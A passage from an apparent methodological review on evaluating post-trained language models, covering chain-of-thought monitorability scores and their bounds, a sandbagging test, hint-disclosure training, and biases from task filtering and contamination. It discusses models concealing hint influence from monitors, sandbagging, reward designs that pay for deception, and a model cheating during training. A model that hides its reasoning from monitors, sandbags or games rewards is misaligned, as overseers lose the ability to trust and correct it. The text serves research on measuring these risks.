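Across the trained versions, changes in the answer rate accounted for most of the change in stereotyped answers. Three training runs on the restyled text raised that rate by an average of 0.82 points, or about 67 questions. Three runs on the same prompts with the original text lowered it by 1.53 points. Every run in the first set had a higher answer rate than every run in the second, which suggests that the style of the training text caused the difference. With so few runs, though, there would be a one in ten chance of the two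 sets separating completely by luck alone.

The share of stereotyped answers changed little, but Han does not conclude that the model's underlying preferences stayed the same. The trained versions answered a different set of questions. They could have become more prone to stereotypes on the old questions while giving fewer stereotyped answers on the new ones, which would have kept the overall share stable.

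Han also measured how often the models' financial advice included warnings, such as that investors could lose their money. Style training reduced these warnings by about 22 points. To find out how much of this came from shorter responses, Han told both the base model and the style-trained model what length to write. The gap shrank to between 3 and 5 points at 400 characters or more, and disappeared at 200 or fewer. Setting the length for both models is sounder than comparing responses that happened to be the same length, because the base model may write briefly only for unusual questions.

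The result for financial advice is less secure than the one for stereotypes. Han could not confirm afterwards which version of the model had produced each set of responses. Agreement between the two automatic detectors of warnings also ranged from 0.44 to 0.99, depending on which version had produced the text.

Accuracy measured only on answered questions has the same weakness, and training for reasoning is likely to expose it. Han cites Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that reasoning fine-tuning makes models about 24 percent worse at declining to answer.

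### How the monitorability score works

It is hard to tell whether a model followed a hint, because it might have given the hinted answer anyway. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and other OpenAI researchers proposed running the model many times on each question, with and without the hint, to estimate how many answers the hint must have changed.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, set out the calculation. Suppose a model attempts a question 100 times without a hint and gives the answer in question 20 times, so p₀ = 0.2. With the hint, it gives that answer 60 times in 100, so p₁ = 0.6. About 20 of the 60 answers would have occurred anyway, which leaves at least 40 that the hint caused. As a share of the hinted answers, this minimum is

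R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 2/3.

A second language model, the monitor, then reads the reasoning behind the 60 answers and judges whether the hint influenced them. If it flags 42, the observed detection rate d is 0.7. The score compares that rate with the minimum:

sensitivity = min(1, d/R)

Here d/R is 1.05, which the formula caps at 1. The monitor gets the maximum score because it flagged at least as many answers as the hint must have caused, although nobody knows whether it flagged the right ones.

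A monitor that flagged everything would also get full marks for sensitivity, so the score includes a penalty for false alarms. Let s₁ be the share of attempts that the monitor leaves unflagged when the model had the hint but gave another answer, and s₀ the share it leaves unflagged when there was no hint. Then

monitorability score = sensitivity × √(s₁ × s₀).

With s₁ = 0.90 and s₀ = 0.98, the score is 0.94. Researchers calculate it for each question and average the results.

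*CoT monitorability* (2026), a blog post on the choice of metric, explains that multiplying detection by specificity (the share of innocent attempts left unflagged) gives a score that doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves. Suppose a monitor catches 80 percent of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 10 percent of innocent attempts. Its score on F1, a common alternative, is 0.82 if the model misbehaves in 40 percent of attempts but only 0.38 if it misbehaves in 4 percent, because false alarms then outnumber correct flags by three to one. Detection times specificity is 0.72 in both cases.

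Measuring honesty and monitorability only where a behaviour occurs makes it easier to compare models that misbehave at different rates, but the misbehaviour itself may still differ between them. In the worked example, the score would not reflect the fall in followed hints from 40 to 10, but it would depend on which 10 remained.

The score can also rise because hints influence the model less. Suppose the monitor flags 30 percent of the hinted answers both before and after training. If p₀ stays at 0.2 while p₁ falls from 0.6 to 0.25, R falls from 2/3 to 0.2, and sensitivity rises from 0.45 to the maximum of 1. Greater resistance to hints is an improvement, but the model's reasoning need not be any more informative.

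### When noise passes for an effect

If a hint does not make the hinted answer more common, R is zero or negative and the score is meaningless. *Monitoring Monitorability* therefore leaves out every question without a positive estimated effect. It also withholds a test's result if fewer than 10 percent of the questions have a positive estimate. A follow-up paper, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports that these rules do not always exclude noise.

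Suppose hints have no effect, and the model gives the hinted answer 20 percent of the time with or without them. With 30 attempts in each condition, the estimated effect will still be positive on about 44 percent of questions. A test in which no hint worked would therefore easily meet the 10 percent requirement.

The questions that pass would have an average apparent effect of about 9 points. To get a perfect score, the monitor would have to flag more than a third of the hinted answers, even though the hints caused none of them. A monitor that correctly flagged none would score zero, and the model would look impossible to monitor.

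Requiring a larger effect removes most of these questions. But if researchers use the same attempts for selection and scoring, the estimated effects on the questions that pass will be too large, because of regression to the mean. That makes R too high and the score too low.

Guan and colleagues now split the 30 attempts in each condition into sets of 18 and 12. A question qualifies if the hint's estimated effect in the first set is at least 1.96 times its standard error. For example, if the model gave the hinted answer in 4 of 18 attempts without the hint, it would have to give it in at least 10 of 18 with the hint. They calculate the score from the other 12 attempts. They also require a positive effect in those 12, which brings back a little of the bias, but this should rarely matter on questions where the hint has a strong effect.

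The stricter rule changed one of OpenAI's results. One test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly) uses a prompt that encourages the model to give a particular wrong answer. The 2025 paper had reported an apparent drop in monitorability on this test late in a large reinforcement learning run. When the researchers read the late attempts, they found that many of the wrong answers were on questions where the prompt had little effect, and often weren't the answers the prompt had suggested. They appeared to be ordinary mistakes, so there was no sandbagging for the monitor to detect.

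Under the new rule, fewer than 10 percent of the questions qualified from about step 600 onwards, so the researchers no longer report a score for that part of the run. The apparent drop was a selection effect. But the corrected result does not show that monitorability stayed the same, because too little sandbagging remained to measure it.

Under the stricter rule, however, the score covers only questions on which the prompt has a strong effect. A model might explain a strong influence openly but leave weaker ones out of its reasoning, and the score would not show the difference.

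### Bounds on what the monitor caught

Even with unlimited attempts, the score cannot measure the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor detects, which is what researchers most want to know. Fu and colleagues call this share causal recall and show that the score's sensitivity term is only an upper bound on it.

The earlier example shows why. Of 60 hinted answers, the hint caused at least 40, and the monitor flagged 42. If the flagged answers include all 40 that the hint caused, causal recall is 1. But the monitor may instead have flagged all 20 answers that would have occurred anyway. Only 22 flags then remain for the 40 that the hint caused, and causal recall is 22/40, or 0.55. The general formula is

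max(0, (d + R − 1)/R) ≤ causal recall ≤ min(1, d/R).

The hint may have caused more than 40 of the answers if it also steered the model away from the hinted answer on other attempts. The bounds still hold, because both extremes move closer to 0.7 as the number of caused answers grows. If the hint caused all 60, causal recall is exactly the observed 0.7.

The width of the range depends mainly on how often the model gives the hinted answer without the hint. The table keeps p₁ at 0.6 and observed detection at 0.7:

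| Rate without the hint (p₀) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

More attempts make the estimates of p₀, p₁ and d more precise but cannot close this gap. Researchers can narrow it by choosing hints that point to answers the model almost never gives without them.

OpenAI published equivalent bounds on 20 October 2026 in *Beyond g-mean²*, a note by Guan, Xie and Baker. Fu and colleagues cite the note and report that they derived their bounds independently.

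### Training a model to mention its hints

Fu and colleagues used both bounds to test whether training can make reasoning easier to monitor. They trained three models in three ways. The first was fine-tuning on explanations written by a copy of the model that had extra guidance. The second was reinforcement learning with a monitor in the reward. The third was training the model on its own attempts, with a guided copy of the original model supplying the training signal for each token. They tested the resulting models with three monitors on 12 tasks.

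They calculated two scores by multiplying the upper and lower bounds by the specificity s₁. Averaged over the tasks, the upper-bound score rose in all 27 combinations of model, method and monitor, and the lower-bound score rose in 26.

A rise in both bounds still doesn't prove that detection improved. If the ranges overlap, the true value could have fallen from the top of the base model's range to the bottom of the trained model's. A stricter test is whether the trained model's lower bound is above the base model's upper bound. The published averages meet this standard in 14 of the 27 combinations, although two of the margins are below 0.2 points and could easily be noise. The clearest case is Mistral Small 3.2-24B after reinforcement learning. With one monitor, its range rose from 36.6–45.8 to 61.6–76.3 on a scale of 0 to 100.

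On individual tasks, the two bounds sometimes moved in opposite directions. After the third kind of training, Qwen3.5-4B's upper-bound score on logic questions with a suggested answer rose by 12.45 points, while its lower-bound score fell by 6.22. Reporting only the usual score would have made this look like a clear improvement.

A change in the hint's effect can produce this pattern even if the monitor flags the hinted answers just as often. If d stays at 0.6 while R falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the upper bound rises from 0.67 to 0.86 and the lower bound falls from 0.56 to 0.43. Such a result doesn't show whether detection got better or worse.

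In the reinforcement learning runs, a model earned 4 points if it gave the answer the prompt was pushing it toward and its reasoning attributed the answer to that push. It lost 2 points if it did only one of these, and earned nothing if it did neither. In the deception tasks, a model therefore earned more by deceiving and explaining why than by answering honestly. This reward may teach disclosure effectively, but it could also make the behaviour itself more common. A higher monitorability score cannot rule that out, so studies should report p₁ beside it.

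### OpenAI's findings on reinforcement learning

OpenAI has mixed evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes models harder to monitor. The sandbagging result shows how easily selection can mislead. Xiong and colleagues found that the training data also matter.

OpenAI also examined several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, whose written reasoning it had accidentally graded during reinforcement learning. Grading the reasoning could teach a model to hide whatever lowers its grade. The company found no clear reduction in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough such pressure would make reasoning less informative, and aims to avoid applying it.

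Other studies use substitutes that do not require the model to misbehave. One is controllability, a model's ability to deliberately shape its written reasoning. A model with little of this ability would probably struggle to hide its intentions from a monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability was low, rose with model size, and fell quickly with more post-training.

That finding did not hold for all reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can both increase controllability. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on the kind of training, but they don't support a general rule that reinforcement learning raises or lowers controllability.

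The November study also measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text in pretraining did better at this, and some changes in architecture also helped. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. It calls both measures imperfect substitutes for monitorability.

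Researchers can calculate both measures over every task, so a change in how often a model misbehaves does not change which tasks are counted. But the measures describe what a model could conceal, which may differ from what it does conceal. A model may be able to solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, yet write it out anyway. It may also have little control over its reasoning and still fail to mention something that influenced its answer.

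### Making the comparison fair

The simplest remedy is to publish the counts. In the worked example, readers could use the numbers of disclosed, undisclosed and unfollowed hints to calculate every rate, including undisclosed hint-following over all 100 questions. Readers could also see how little evidence remains after training. The 95 percent confidence interval for 3 disclosures in 10 cases runs from about 7 to 65 percent, which includes the base model's 50 percent.

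To find out whether the model's openness changed, researchers need to compare both models on questions where both follow the hint. With several attempts per question, they also have to give each question equal weight. Suppose each model attempts two questions 100 times:

| | Hints followed by base model | Hints followed by trained model | Disclosure rate, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 90 | 10 | 80% |
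| Question B | 50 | 50 | 20% |

Training has not changed disclosure on either question. But when the attempts are pooled, the base model discloses 82 of the 140 hints it followed, or 59 percent, and the trained model discloses 18 of 60, or 30 percent. Pooling brings back the composition effect because the base model has many more attempts from question A. Averaging the two questions' rates instead gives 50 percent for both models.

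Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, used this kind of comparison to study a change in how a model runs. Looped models pass their internal calculations through the same layers several times, so they can do more computation without writing it out. They ran two such models with four, six and eight loops, and kept only the questions on which the hint had a positive estimated effect at all three loop counts.

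When the prompt told the smaller model to conceal the hint, its sensitivity on logic questions fell from 77.9 percent with four loops to 41.8 percent with eight. Sensitivity also fell on science and engineering questions, but the trends were weaker or different on the other five tasks. Each comparison used the same questions, so a change in which questions qualified cannot explain the drop on logic.

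The shared set also reduces the number of questions that qualify by chance. Wang and colleagues made only four attempts per condition. If a hint has no effect and the model gives the hinted answer half the time, its estimated effect will be positive about 36 percent of the time at one setting, but only about 5 percent of the time at all three.

Restricting the comparison to shared questions leaves out every question on which training stopped the model from following the hint, which may be training's most important benefit. Fu and colleagues' comparison has the same limit, because it includes only questions where the hint had a positive estimated effect on both the base and the trained model. Researchers need a rate over all questions to capture that benefit. If few shared questions remain, they can report bounds or test new hints that both models still follow, but the results for new hints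 apply only to hints of that kind.

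## Reporting, checking and designing a study

Readers can account for a task filter only if the study describes it. They need to know how many tasks the filter removed, which model's attempts it relied on, how many attempts that model made at each task, and the maximum length of each attempt.

### What recent papers disclose

The table below covers nine studies from 2025 and 2026 that select tasks by success rate. Five came from a single search for 2026 training recipes that filter tasks this way. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) describes a general reasoning model, *P1-VL* (2026) a model for physics competition problems with diagrams, *S1-VL* (2026) one for scientific images, *AgentOmnia* (2026) a family of agents, and *Sage-Med* (2026) a medical model.

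The other four describe their filters at more length. Three appeared in earlier sections: those by Cheng and colleagues on the Guru dataset, by Wang and colleagues on Nemotron-Cascade, and by Shan Yang. In the fourth, *POPE* (2026), Qu, Setlur and colleagues teach a model to solve hard mathematics problems by showing it the opening of a correct solution during training.

Nine papers are too few to show what is usual in the field, and the search favoured papers that discuss filtering. A dash means the search found no figure, but the paper may still contain one, since such details are often in an appendix or released code.

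| Study | Tasks before → after | Filtering model | Attempts per task | Tasks kept | Use of excluded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 209,600 → 91,900 | One weak and one strong Qwen model | 16 by each | Neither too easy for the weak model nor unsolved by the strong one | Trained a comparison model on unfiltered mathematics |
| Wang and colleagues | 49,000 → 14,000 | AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 16 | Solved less than 75% of the time | — |
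| Qu and colleagues | — | The base model | 128, up to 32,000 tokens | Never solved | Added easier problems in comparison runs |
| *Falcon-H1R* | — | The fine-tuned model about to be trained | 8, up to 32,000 tokens | Not always solved, with fewer of the never-solved | — |
| *P1-VL* | — | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 72 | Solved at most 70% of the time | — |
| *S1-VL* | — → 20,000 | — | 10 | Solved less than 40% of the time | — |
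| *AgentOmnia* | — → 5,000 | The fine-tuned model about to be trained | — | Solved 0 to 80% of the time | — |
| *Sage-Med* | — | The model answering the tasks | 8, for closed-answer tasks only | — | — |
| Shan Yang (test set) | — → 300 | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | — | Solved at least sometimes | Tested 671 problems that had not passed the filter |

The studies use very different rules to select tasks. Qu and colleagues, for example, keep only the problems that many other developers discard. The rules also differ in precision. For a task with a true success rate of 70 percent, the standard error of the estimate is about 5 percentage points with 72 attempts and 16 with 8. Under the rule in *S1-VL*, a task with a true success rate of 50 percent would have a 17 percent chance of qualifying as hard.

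Token limits also affect these labels. Qu and colleagues warn that a short limit can make easy problems look hard, and that such problems are often easy to train on because the model only has to learn to write less. They therefore allow 32,000 tokens when selecting problems.

Eight of the nine filters select training tasks. If a study then tests its models on separate benchmarks, as Cheng's and Wang's teams do, the pilot scores play no part in the results. Qu and colleagues also report results on the problems they selected. Their comparison between training methods is fair because every trained model makes new attempts. Comparing those models with a base score of zero would be unfair, because the unchanged base model would solve some of the problems if it also made new attempts. After 128 failures on each problem, it would still solve about 20 percent of them at least once in 32 new attempts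 if success rates in the pool were spread evenly between 0 and 1, or about 4 percent if most were near 0 or 1. Yang avoids this error by giving both models new attempts at every problem.

Some papers report how many tasks each filter removed. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) starts with 12,275 programming problems and reports that 6,706 remained after one filter, 3,928 after checks that run the code, and 3,061 after a filter based on extra tests. From these counts, a reader can see which step removed the most problems and ask what kind they were.

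Other filters depend on the model's behaviour. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes removing tasks on which the model had successfully cheated during training. This is sensible for training, but a study that measured cheating only on the remaining tasks would understate how often the model cheats.

Even a full description of the training problems omits any filtering of the model's attempts to solve them. In the first stage of mathematics training, Wang and colleagues ignored attempts longer than 24,000 tokens, which at the start were 30 to 50 percent of all attempts. In the next stage, they raised the limit to 32,000 tokens and counted longer attempts as failures.

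Yang collected such settings for 20 released models from their papers, model cards, blog posts and training scripts. The final training limits ranged from about 3,600 to 52,000 tokens. Developers reported scores at a limit of 32,000 tokens for 18 models and 90,000 for the other two, so at least 15 of the models had a higher limit in testing than in training. For three models, Yang found no record of the sampling temperature, which controls how random the training attempts are. For another, the paper gives a training limit of 24,000 tokens, but the model card gives 32,000.

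### A proposed minimum standard

Tu and colleagues propose a three-part standard. The first part, equal budgets, requires a study to give both models the same number of attempts and the same sampling settings, and to plot accuracy against the number of attempts, using at least three random seeds.

A study should report how many questions each model left unanswered, its accuracy on the questions both models attempted, and how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. If a language model grades the answers, the study should also show how much the scores change when the grading prompt changes.

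The third part is a check for contamination, which is when the base model has already seen the test problems. Tu and colleagues also ask for the dataset versions, prompts and filtering rules, but they don't ask for any test of the tasks that the filters removed.

One study rescored seven trained models under uniform settings and compared the results with 14 published scores. Eight of the new scores were lower and six were higher. The largest difference was for Open-RS3 on AIME 2024, where the published score was 46.7 percent and the new one was 30.9 percent. The results show that scores depend heavily on how researchers measure them, but not that gains from training are exaggerated. The comparison includes only trained models, and the same change of settings might also lower a base model's score.

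Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 factual questions unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was nearly the same, at 17.4 and 17.1 percent respectively. A third model, fine-tuned on worked reasoning, left only 76 unanswered, so reinforcement learning is not the only training that has this effect. Between DeepSeek's models, the number of unanswered questions also fell, from 480 to 81, but accuracy on the questions both attempted rose from 27.5 to 34.6 percent.

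Tu and colleagues count a question as unanswered if their program finds no answer in the response. Some of the 2,492 counted as unanswered may therefore have been answered in a format the program can't parse, which is another reason to check the grader on each model's outputs.

### When the base model has seen the test

Contamination can make a gain in recall look like a gain in reasoning. If a base model has memorised a solution but rarely produces it, post-training may help the model recall it. Memorised problems also look easy in a pilot run, so contamination can affect which tasks a difficulty filter keeps.

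Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for memorization by giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and letting it continue. The model reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6 percent of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6 percent. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On LiveMathBench problems released in 2025, after the Qwen model, neither model completed any problem exactly.

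The problem text has to be cut early enough that a model can't easily guess the rest. Given 80 percent of the text, even Llama completed 17.8 percent of the MATH-500 problems, probably because the last few words are often predictable. Tu and colleagues note that the test can also miss contamination, for example when a model has seen a reworded version of a problem.

Wu and colleagues then asked whether memorisation explains why random rewards can raise this Qwen model's MATH-500 score. They generated new arithmetic problems and trained the model on 700 of them at a time. Correct rewards steadily improved its results on 300 held-out problems, while random rewards gave no reliable improvement. They concluded that the gains on MATH-500 came mainly from memorised answers. They also found that much of the apparent gain came from the chat template, a standard prompt layout, because using it had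 lowered the base model's score before training.

The experiment is good evidence that random rewards did not teach the model general mathematical skill, but weaker evidence that memorisation caused the gains. The new problems were long calculations, unlike most of MATH-500, and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to the model's habit of writing code, which might also have helped on one kind of problem and not the other.

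Developers often screen their training data for test problems. Wang and colleagues removed problems that shared a run of nine words with common mathematics benchmarks, and *Step 3.5 Flash* excluded problems from competitions held between 2024 and 2026. These checks cannot remove what a model learned in pretraining. It is safer to test on problems published after the base model's training data ends, although such sets are often small. AIME 2025, for example, has only 30 problems.

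Keeping test problems out of the training set also proves less than it seems to. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained some models on a benchmark's training problems and others on its test problems, then scored them all on the test problems. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training problems | Trained on test problems |
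|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.8 | 74.4 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.1 | 91.8 |
| DeepScaleR | 35.7 | 44.7 | 42.6 |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 75.1 | 75.6 |

Training on the test problems gave almost no advantage. Chen and colleagues conclude that a good score on unseen problems of the same kind is no longer good evidence of how well a model will generalise. With supervised fine-tuning, however, training on the test problems gave a large advantage, raising the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH score from 23.6 to 64.2 percent.

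The training sets were much larger than the test sets, which explains part of the result. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on a fifth of GSM8K's training problems, roughly as many as in its test set, scored 83.5 percent. The same model scored 88.9 percent when trained on the test problems instead, and 83.0 percent before either kind of training. Training on the test problems therefore did help when the two sets were similar in size. The experiment also doesn't show that contamination in pretraining is harmless, because a model pretrained on worked solutions can memorise more than one that is only rewarded for right answers.

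### Adding the excluded tasks back

The cheapest way to improve a study is to measure the baseline with new attempts after selecting the tasks or, if there is no money for new attempts, to split the pilot attempts, using some to select tasks and the rest to measure the baseline. Neither method shows how training affected the excluded tasks.

For that, researchers can test a random sample of the excluded tasks. Suppose a filter keeps 200 of 1,000 tasks, and training raises accuracy on them by 22.5 points. The researchers also test 100 of the 800 excluded tasks, chosen at random, and find a gain of 4 points. The estimated gain over the whole pool is

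0.2 × 22.5 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.7 points.

An unweighted average over the 300 tested tasks would give 16.3 points, which is wrong because each excluded task in the sample represents eight. The error bars should use the same weights. If gains vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, the estimate of 7.7 has a standard error of about 2.4, nearly all of it due to the excluded group. Testing 60 kept tasks and 240 excluded ones instead would reduce the standard error to 1.7 with the same number of tests.

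The sample of excluded tasks has to be random, because a few picked as interesting examples cannot represent the rest. The method also cannot cover tasks that never entered the pool or that no program can grade. If the filter removed tasks because attempts ran too long, the new tests must allow longer attempts.

### Reporting results by difficulty

A study that has tested a broad range of tasks can report the gain at each level of difficulty without running more tests. An average can hide differences between levels. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained five models, each on one of the MATH benchmark's five difficulty levels. The models had nearly the same average score across all levels, but those trained on easy problems did worse on hard ones.

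Readers can also combine such results in proportion to their own mix of tasks. In the earlier example with four groups, training added 5 points on the hardest tasks and 25 on the fairly hard ones. Someone whose work is split evenly between these two groups would expect a gain of about 15 points, rather than the whole-pool figure of 10.8 or the filtered figure of 22.5.

Difficulty levels based on the base model's success rates need a fresh baseline. They also depend on the base model, so two studies' "hard" groups may contain quite different problems. And a breakdown by difficulty can miss differences between subjects, like those in Cheng's filtering experiment.

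### Comparison arms

An untrained arm is a copy of the base model that is treated the same as the trained model except for the training. Adding one takes about as much work as testing one more model. It cannot show whether a real gain came from the rewards or from something else in the training.

A random-reward arm can help with that, but it needs another training run. In Wu's version, each attempt has a 50 percent chance of earning a reward, whatever the answer. If correct rewards raise a score by 20 points and random rewards raise it by 12, most of the gain did not depend on rewarding correct answers. The remaining 8 points are only a rough estimate of what the correct rewards added, because random rewards can also hurt performance. They lowered a Llama model's scores in Wu's tests and made training unstable on the new arithmetic problems, so one random-reward run is not enough.

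### Randomising the training filter

Measuring the effect of a training filter takes still more runs. Researchers can draw several random training sets of the same size from both the whole pool and the filtered pool, train a copy of the base model on each set, and test every copy on the same tasks. The sample size is the number of training runs, not the number of test problems. With four runs from each pool, if the filter had no effect, all the scores from one pool would be higher than all the scores from the other less than 3 percent of the time.

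*Arctic-SWE* (2026), which trains agents to repair software, includes a simpler version of this design. A language model judged each task, rejecting 30 percent because their tests were too loose and rewriting the problem descriptions of another 16 percent. The developers then built a control training set of the same size, mostly from rejected tasks.

Two weaknesses in the control set make it harder to measure the filter's effect. One of the set's three sources had too few rejected tasks, so 31.5 percent of the tasks taken from that source had passed the filter. This makes the filter look less useful than it is. The control set also kept the original problem descriptions, so the comparison combines the effect of choosing better tasks with the effect of rewriting their descriptions.

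A control set made of rejected tasks also differs from an unfiltered one, which would include the tasks the judge accepted, 59 percent of those from the same source. Suppose a model scores 50 percent after training on accepted tasks and 40 percent after training on rejected ones. A model trained on the unfiltered mixture might score about 46 percent. The filter would then add about 4 points over no filter, although the comparison with rejected tasks would show a difference of 10.

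The benefit of a filter can depend on how the tasks relate to one another. Prakash and Buvanesh found that adding easier puzzles let a model learn hard ones it had never solved. In mathematics, however, Qu and colleagues found that adding easy problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but the model ended up solving fewer of them than when it trained on hard problems alone.

In a smaller experiment with one easy and one hard problem, the easy problem greatly slowed learning of the hard one when the two were unrelated, but slowed it much less when they were closely related. This may agree with Prakash and Buvanesh's study, where easier puzzles helped only when they required the same method as the hard ones. Even a well-randomised experiment would give a result for only one pool, one base model and one training method.

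### Registering predictions

Registering predictions takes almost no compute, but researchers have to do it before they see the results. They publish what they expect to find and how they will test it, including which tasks they will exclude. This makes it harder to choose a task filter afterwards because it gives the best result.

Yang registered predictions for a group of added models before generating their outputs. One prediction was that reliability, measured on problems both models finish, would rise by less than 3 points on average and by no more than 10 for any model. This held with physics and MATH-500 combined, where the average rise was 1.7 points, but failed on physics alone, where the average was 4.2 points and one model gained 10.8. Yang reports both results, but without the registration a reader could not tell whether Yang had combined the benchmarks to get the smaller figure.

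A registered prediction can still be a weak test. Yang also predicted that finishing more attempts would explain most of the change in scores at tight token limits. This held for all ten models it applied to, but Yang notes that this was likely, since every base model often ran out of tokens at those limits. Registering a biased filter also doesn't remove its bias, even if the study follows its plan exactly.

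### A checklist applied to an invented abstract

The following abstract is invented, but each of its claims has a common form.

1. We trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on 20,000 mathematics problems.
2. On 500 hard problems that the base model could not solve, accuracy rose from 0 to 24 percent.
3. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 52 to 75 percent.
4. The trained model solved 31 competition problems that the base model could not.
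5. It also became more honest, disclosing 60 percent of the hints it followed, up from 40 percent.
6. Reinforcement learning therefore gives language models new reasoning abilities.

For each sentence, the table lists the questions to ask and shows how the researchers might rewrite it after answering them. The new figures are also invented.

| Sentence | What to ask | The sentence after the check |
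|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many problems did the filter remove, and by what rule? | We trained on 20,000 problems with short numerical answers, chosen from 150,000 because the base model solved them 20 to 80 percent of the time. |
| 2 | Does the zero come from the attempts that selected the problems? | On 500 problems that the base model failed in four pilot attempts, accuracy rose from 14 to 24 percent. |
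| 3 | Could both models finish? Could the grader read both models' answers? Had the base model seen the test? | With 32,000 tokens and a lenient grader, accuracy rose from 70 to 76 percent on MATH-500, and from 31 to 36 percent on newer problems. |
| 4 | How many attempts did each model have, and how many problems did the trained model lose? | In 64 attempts each, the trained model solved 31 problems that the base model missed, and missed 28 that the base model solved. |
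| 5 | How many hints did each model follow, and did disclosure change on the hints both followed? | The model followed 50 of 500 hints, down from 200. On the hints both models followed, disclosure did not change. |
| 6 | Which models, tasks and training sets does the evidence cover? | This training made one model more reliable on problems like those it trained on. On a random sample of the excluded problems, it gained 2 points. |

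When a paper leaves a question unanswered, readers can sometimes estimate how much the answer matters. For the second sentence, suppose the true success rates in the original pool were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. The problems that the model failed on all four attempts would still have an average true success rate of 17 percent. That could account for most of the reported 24-point gain, so the claim needs a baseline measured with new attempts on the selected problems. For the fifth sentence, the counts matter more than the percentages. The base model followed 120 hints without disclosing them, and the trained model did so with 20.

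The corrected abstract still describes useful training, since the model scores 10 points higher on the hard problems and follows far fewer misleading hints. But the evidence no longer supports the claims that the model gained new abilities or became more open about the hints it follows.
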